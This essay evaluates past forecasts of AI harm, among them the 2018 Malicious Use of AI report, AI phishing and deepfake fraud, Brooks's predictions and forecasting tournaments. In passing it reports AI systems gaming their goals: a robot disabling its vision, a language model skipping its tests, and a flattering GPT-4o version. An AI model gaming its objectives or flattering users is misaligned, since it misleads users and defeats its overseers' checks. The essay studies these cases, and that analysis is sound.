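*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covered deliberate harm. It began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, the same month as Parliament's vote. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Joanna Bryson, who had criticized the idea of electronic persons, so robot ethicists were not cut off from these ideas.

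Their main argument was about the cost of labour. Suppose a fraudster spends $10 worth of time researching each target and writing a personal email. If 1% of 1,000 targets lose $500 each, the fraudster spends $10,000 to steal $5,000. If AI can do the research and writing for five cents a target, the cost falls to $50 and the same fraud makes a profit of $4,950. Brundage and colleagues added that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language.

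Warnings about AI-written phishing were right. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of participants clicked on a link in emails that AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked on a link in ordinary spam. The 101 participants had agreed to take part in a study, which may have made them less careful.

Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why imitated voices could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. In 2019 a British energy company lost €220,000 to a caller who sounded like its parent company's chief executive, and its insurer blamed voice-imitation software. Brundage and colleagues also suggested that chatbots might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call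 with fake colleagues.

The forecast of automated hacking was also right, but whether its timing was right depends on which version is used. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of "no publicly documented evidence of AI-based attacks". They considered only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, or by early 2023, so the attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025 came late. Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarised the forecast as rapid growth in cybercrime "during the next decade", and by that version the attacks would be on time.

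Their predictions about politics have held up less well so far. They feared that fake videos and personalised propaganda would undermine public debate. Fakes are now common, but researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no good evidence that these measurably changed the result of the 2024 American election. The effect of fakes on trust is harder to measure.

Most surprisingly, Brundage and colleagues did not discuss the harm that deepfakes were already doing to the women shown in them. They knew that people had begun putting faces into pornographic videos in late 2017, but they treated this as an "early sign of the potential decline of 'seeing is believing'" and wrote about websites' efforts to stop it.

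*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also discussed robots at length, while acknowledging that much of robotics had progressed more slowly than other parts of AI. In one scenario, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb joins the other cleaners at a German ministry, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The report presented such scenes as illustrations, not definite forecasts. But it did expect new kinds of physical attack, such as one by thousands of tiny drones. No well-known terrorist attack has used a self-steering swarm.

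### Scoring the two documents

| Question | AI systems will game their goals | Attackers will use AI for fraud and hacking | Terrorists will use autonomous robots and swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harm occur? | Partly | Yes | No |
| Through the technology named? | Partly | Yes | Cannot tell |
| When expected? | Cannot tell | Partly | No |
| In proportion to attention? | No | No | No |
| Did the remedy fit? | Partly | Partly | Cannot tell |

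Politicians of the period gave too little attention to reward hacking and AI-run fraud, and Brundage and colleagues gave too much to robot attacks. The remedy for misuse is rated "partly" because one of the measures Brundage and colleagues suggested was letting customers use a powerful model through a central provider without getting a copy of it. Most leading American companies now sell access this way, which let Anthropic detect the hackers and close their accounts. This safeguard does not work for models that anyone can download.

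The two documents did better than the resolution mainly because they described what learning systems in general might do. A cleaning robot that disables its vision and a language model that skips its tests have the same problem, but a rule about the robot's body would not apply to the model.

Neither document predicted ChatGPT. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already published the key paper, but he had "no idea it would be LLMs" (large language models).

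### Should an agenda about robots have covered software?

A defender of the robot ethicists could say that generative AI was outside their subject, which was robots. Robots also pose special dangers because they have bodies. Grossman's column in net.wars recalls the engineer Bill Smart telling the first We Robot conference, "My iPhone can't stab me in my bed." At a more recent meeting, she felt that AI without a body "had swallowed the robots".

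This is a good defence of someone like Robert Sparrow, who was writing about care homes, but not of the European Parliament, whose resolution referred to "robotics and AI" throughout and asked for legislation on both. The British MPs' report had artificial intelligence in its title, and the Stanford and White House reports were about AI in general.

The technology's key paper had not yet appeared, so it is fairer to ask whether any of them could have written rules that would cover it than whether they described it. By early 2017 there were plenty of reasons to include software that talks to people. The chatbot Xiaoice had millions of users, and in March 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn another, Tay, within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. If Parliament had applied its designers' licence to any machine that converses with people, the licence's requirement that machines identify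 themselves would have covered ChatGPT.

The European Commission did something similar in its first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The draft defined AI as software, with no need for a body, and proposed that chatbots identify themselves and that users label deepfakes. But it sorted most systems by their intended purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and had no separate rules for a model that could do all of these things. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations and expanded them after ChatGPT came out.

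## What the record says about present forecasts of AI risk

Robot ethicists rarely said when their warnings would come true, so it is hard to tell how far ahead they could see. Others published dated forecasts about the same machines, and enough of those dates have passed to show where experts tend to go wrong.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Most have one of three labels. "No earlier than 2028" means he does not expect the event before 2028, "by 2028" means he expects it by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. As the dates pass, he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

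In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his list of predictions had held up well and that, overall, he had been a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had thought him pessimistic. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. In July 2026 he marked seven more predictions before their dates because he thought their outcomes were already certain, which left 19 open.

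These results are better evidence that other people's promises were unrealistic than that Brooks had foresight. In 17 of his 18 predictions about cars, he said only that something would not happen before a certain year, or before 2050. A prediction like that fails only if the technology arrives early. Car companies were promising far too much in 2018, so anyone who added several years to each promise would have done well. Brooks has had more trouble predicting the date by which something will happen. He expected space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in that business stopped flying in 2024 and the other paused in January 2026.

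Brooks's prediction of a "next big thing" in AI is more impressive, because it gave a latest date (2027) as well as an earliest one (2023). Large language models arrived on time, though he says he was lucky with the date. In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he still thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. A legislator who trusted the prediction in 2018 would have expected a major advance, but would not have known whether to write rules for chatbots, robots or something else.

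Brooks also grades his own predictions. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened early but, in his view, are not what companies promised. Waymo's robotaxis are his main example, because people still help the cars. But he counted services like Waymo's when he graded his prediction that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, so "driverless" does not mean the same thing throughout his table.

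Brooks explains both choices, and the second made his prediction easier to prove wrong. He can also be hard on himself. He had expected companies to release a conversational program with long-term memory in 2025, and he marked this as too optimistic because language models have no lasting memory of their own. Another judge might have accepted chatbots that save notes about earlier conversations. An independent judge would probably have applied one definition throughout, though this might not have lowered his score.

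Forecasters who write their own questions also have the advantage of being able to leave out subjects they know little about. In 2018, Brooks nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall from about $14,000 to $200, but he left this out because he knew little about cryptocurrency. That was wise, but his list therefore shows how well he does on questions he felt able to answer. His newer predictions, which run to 2036, will also be harder to score. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects language models that can explain which data led to which outputs to be "key" to sensible uses of the technology. People could argue for years about whether that came true.

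### Surveys and tournaments

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the forecasters do not choose the questions. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Their answers depended heavily on the wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation within 122 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 77-year gap shows how unstable these opinions were.

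The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

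Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the chance they gave to what actually happened on four questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

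The four questions were far from independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities in each column is therefore misleading. It would put the chance of all four outcomes at about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which would make the experts look about 65 times better.

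Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

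Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, was probably too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

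He blames part of his error on how scores grow. If a model's score doubles every six months from 2%, it reaches 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% over two years. Someone who sees the first rise and expects two more points every six months will predict only 10%.

Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. The result also depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gave about 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%.

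### Late robots and early models

The errors about physical machines and about AI models mostly went in opposite directions.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker (Grace and colleagues' survey) | About 2022 | Robots still mostly slower in 2026 |
| AI matches the best students in the Putnam, an American university maths competition (same survey) | About 2050 | 2025 |
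| Carbon dioxide that machines capture from the air in 2024 (superforecasters in the 2022 tournament) | 320,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (a 2024 survey that Todd cites) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best student scored 90. Researchers' forecasts in the same 2016 survey were at least four years too early for laundry and about 25 years too late for maths.

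People who complain about technology hype have good evidence when they are talking about robots, but poor evidence when they are talking about language models. Brooks argues that people confuse four speeds: how fast researchers have ideas, how fast excitement spreads, how fast companies install a technology, and how fast the economy changes. Language models spread far faster than robots because they run on devices people already own.

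Some companies are still overestimating how fast robots will spread, as companies did in the 2010s. Brooks mentions the head of one robot company who expects humanoids in 10% of American homes, or about 13 million, by 2030. For comparison, launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by about 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for any complex technology. If there were 10,000 humanoids in American homes in 2026 and their number grew at that rate, reaching 13 million would take about 22 years.

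This suggests that people forecasting risk should ask which steps towards a harm need physical objects. Fraud and hacking need only software, so they could arrive sooner than cautious forecasters expect, but a robot army needs factories and could arrive later than AI company leaders expect. But the pattern comes from about ten years of forecasts and might not last if AI becomes good at designing robots.

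### When an "if" turns into a "when"

Long before the European Parliament's resolution, critics had objected to debating technologies that did not exist. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. He argued that they typically moved from a possibility ("if scientists could extend life indefinitely") to a consequence that demanded attention ("then opposing this research would be like murder"), which made readers forget that the possibility might never happen.

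Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, argued that this habit wastes scarce ethical concern and distracts people from technologies already changing their lives. He contrasted it with the climate change debate, in which politicians and the public first made sure that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without anyone asking for an ethics of life under water.

One of his examples was the idea that criminal law should hold intelligent machines responsible for what they do. Ten years later, the European Parliament suggested treating robots as "electronic persons" in civil claims, a status nobody has needed so far. His point about scarce attention also applies to the debate about sex robots, which drew attention away from chatbots.

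Another of Nordmann's examples has aged less well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann replied that this treated uncertainty as a reason to think something likely. He was right about the logic, but a reader who followed his advice would have ignored AI in favour of technologies that looked more credible in 2007.

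Nordmann also discussed a workshop's forecast that brain implants might reach the speed of speech by 2020. Participants had based it on the rate at which paralysed patients could spell words through implants, which had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later. Nordmann doubted that the trend led there at all. In 2023 two American teams reported that paralysed women had communicated through implants at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop was right about the direction, but its date was too early. However, the implants detected attempts to speak rather than thoughts, a distinction Nordmann had insisted on.

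A common reply to Nordmann is that an unlikely harm can still deserve attention if it is bad enough. A 1% chance of a million deaths, for example, has the same expected death toll as 10,000 certain deaths. This argument works only if there is a reason to put the probability at 1%. If the true probability is one in a million, the expected death toll is one, and most speculative warnings do not include enough information to tell these cases apart.

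Seth Lazar, who credits early warnings with limiting discrimination by algorithms, proposes a middle way in which ethicists look ahead only as far as a "technological horizon", the futures they can understand by extending present systems into a society much like today's. Within that horizon, he thinks they should look for features of a technology that make particular harms more or less likely, while engineers can still change those features, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out.

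Lazar thinks this approach is most useful when progress is fast, research quickly leads to products, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and someone can change the result. AI meets most of these conditions more clearly than care robots did. He also argues that attention to future harms need not come at the expense of present ones, and that whether it does is an empirical question.

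Lazar's rule would have improved the robot ethics agenda. In 2017, chatbots that encouraged attachment, drones that followed a target and software that discriminated were all small steps from existing products, whereas robots with their own bank accounts were not. But ethicists who followed the rule might still have missed generative AI, the most important AI development of the decade. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought AI would need general intelligence before it could use language really well, and ChatGPT came out a few months later.

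### Acting early or late

Even with a good forecast, people must still decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and users depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

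Whether it makes sense to build safeguards early depends on how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million to build into a product before launch and $20 million to add afterwards. If legislators are worried about ten possible harms and only one will occur, guarding against all ten early costs $10 million, half as much as waiting for the real one. If they are worried about 40 and only one will occur, acting early costs $40 million and waiting is cheaper. The safeguards are worth building early if at least one warning in 20 is right, or fewer if people would get hurt during the wait.

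Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct later. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for everyone overnight, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Users can also make changes harder. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

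### A current warning in four parts

The second International AI Safety Report, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, warned that AI could help people make biological weapons. Part of its evidence was that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons. The panel also said it was hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still held people back.

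This is a conditional warning, and its parts need different evidence.

| Part | The warning | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Models can give novices real help, and safeguards do not stop them | Supervised trials with harmless tasks, comparing novices with and without AI |
| Harm | Someone injures or kills people with a biological weapon | Investigations of outbreaks and attacks |
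| Technology | General-purpose AI that explains biology and laboratory work | Records of what the attacker asked and what the model answered |
| Date | None | Nothing can test this part until somebody supplies a date |

The condition is the best supported part, although failing to rule something out is weaker than showing it is true. The harm also requires physical steps, such as growing a pathogen, and forecasters have tended to expect physical progress too soon. The warning names a general ability instead of one product, so it is less likely to miss in the way Parliament's definition of a smart robot did.

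Adding a date and a probability would make the warning much easier to score. For example, a panel could give a 2% chance that by the end of 2030 someone with no training in biology will use AI to carry out a biological attack that injures at least 100 people. One such forecast would prove little either way, since a 2% event usually does not happen, but a hundred similar forecasts would show whether the panel's estimates were about right.

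If no attack happens by 2030, the companies may say that their safeguards worked. Models that anyone can download offer a partial check on that claim, because users can often remove the safeguards. If such models became just as capable and nobody misused them, the warning would seem to have been wrong, rather than to have prevented the attack.

If a biological attack happens, investigators will still have to show that AI made a difference, because a determined attacker might have succeeded without it. Alexander (2026) describes a similar problem with elections in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A forecaster may correctly predict that the economy will be weak if the opposition wins, but only because a weak economy helps the opposition win. To separate causation from correlation, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game. The researchers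 can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which is impossible with a biological attack.

### Do the two groups belong together?

People often judge a new forecast by how similar ones turned out. Statisticians call the similar cases a reference class, and the judgment depends on which cases are included. The robot ethicists' mistakes in 2017 are a reason to doubt today's forecasters of AI risk if the two groups belong in the same class.

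There are good reasons to group them together. Both groups warned about technology that was new or did not yet exist, and both made conditional claims that journalists repeated without the condition. People from both groups also worked together on the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

Many robot ethicists were making moral arguments rather than forecasts. Robert Sparrow, for example, argued that a robot cannot give an old person respect, and whether he was right does not depend on anyone building the robot. Many of today's forecasters give probabilities, and they can test models that more than a billion people already use, whereas in 2017 hardly anyone could have tested a robot carer on real patients.

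Grouping warnings by their evidence makes more sense than grouping them by the profession of the people who made them. The researchers who warned about discriminatory algorithms had the best record of the period, and they studied software already in use. People who now measure whether a model can break into a computer network are doing similar work. A forecast of what superintelligent AI will do in 2040 resembles this work less, because it depends on machines that nobody has built and on how governments respond.

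A longer history would help, because a reference class that starts in 2015 covers only one wave of excitement about robots and misses earlier ones that ended in disappointment. Williams and Elzway (2026) argue that most work on robot ethics ignores the history of robotics, and they compare present concerns with the economic and political conditions behind the robots of the 1950s.

Skill at forecasting in general does not guarantee good forecasts about AI. According to Alexander, AI programs now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but both have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", though he reports that some experts see nothing unusual to explain.

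The 2022 tournament offers the most direct test of whether more accurate forecasters worry more about AI. The median expert on AI risk gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so short-term accuracy does not yet support either the higher or the lower estimates. Those questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices, so accuracy on them only partly reflects judgement about AI.

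Extinction also has no useful reference class. Nobody would be left to record that a forecast of human extinction had come true, so every such forecast on record is either wrong or still open, and this would be so whether the risk was small or large.

### Five hits out of seven

The robot ethics agenda had seven main concerns: care robots, attachment, crash dilemmas, legal status, jobs, weapons and discrimination. A generous count treats a concern as a hit if at least one of the harms people feared has at least partly occurred. By that standard, five of the seven (71%) are hits, all except crash dilemmas and legal status.

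Seven cases are too few to support that figure. If each warning had a 50% chance of coming true, independently of the others, at least five of the seven would come true about 23% of the time. A standard method called the Wilson interval gives the range of true hit rates that would fit the result. It includes every rate *p* for which

|5/7 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/7)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the true rate and the share of hits in seven cases. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If the true rate were 36%, the standard error would be about 18 percentage points, and the observed 71% would be just within 1.96 standard errors of it. So 36% is about the lowest true rate that fits the record, and the highest is about 92%. The warnings might therefore usually be wrong or nearly always right.

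The range also depends on what counts as a hit. If the harm must have fully occurred, only discrimination qualifies, and one hit out of seven is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 3% to 51%.

Both ranges are too narrow, because the calculation assumes independent cases. Attachment to chatbots, pressure on office jobs and discrimination by algorithms all depended on progress in machine learning. If that progress had stalled in 2017, several hits might have been misses. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *n* is the number of cases and *r* is the average correlation between them. With seven cases and a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the divisor is 2.8, so the seven cases would carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. The range for five hits out of seven would then widen to roughly 21% to 96%.

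The seven concerns are the ones that people kept discussing, which favours warnings that seem to be coming true. No correction can remove this selection bias. A random sample of ethicists' writing about robots between 2015 and 2018 would include many forgotten warnings and probably fewer accurate ones.

### Less worry or wider uncertainty?

A hit rate, the share of warnings that come true, also leaves out harms that were not on the list. Parliament missed at least five harms from generative AI, including sexual deepfakes and fabricated answers. If each of those five counts as one harm, Parliament anticipated five of the ten harms that occurred, or 50%. The exact figure means little because the harms could be divided differently, but the share of harms that somebody warned about is clearly a separate measure from the hit rate.

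How worried people should be about AI today depends both on how often past warnings came true and on how many harms they missed. Suppose a list gives ten AI risks a 20% chance each, so two harms are expected. If earlier warnings came true half as often as predicted, the forecast for the listed risks should fall to one. But if earlier lists also contained only half of the harms that later occurred, one more harm should be expected from outside the list, which brings the total back to two.

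These numbers are invented, and different ones could raise or lower the total. The example shows that past mistakes can be a reason to doubt each warning without being a reason to expect less harm overall. To take reassurance from the robot ethicists' false alarms, one would also have to explain why today's list of warnings is more complete than theirs was.

Even with wider uncertainty, some warnings are more credible than others. Wider uncertainty counts equally against certainty that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and certainty that it is decades away. It also does not support any particular story about how AI will cause harm, because the earlier debate was wrong most often about the details, especially the type of machine.
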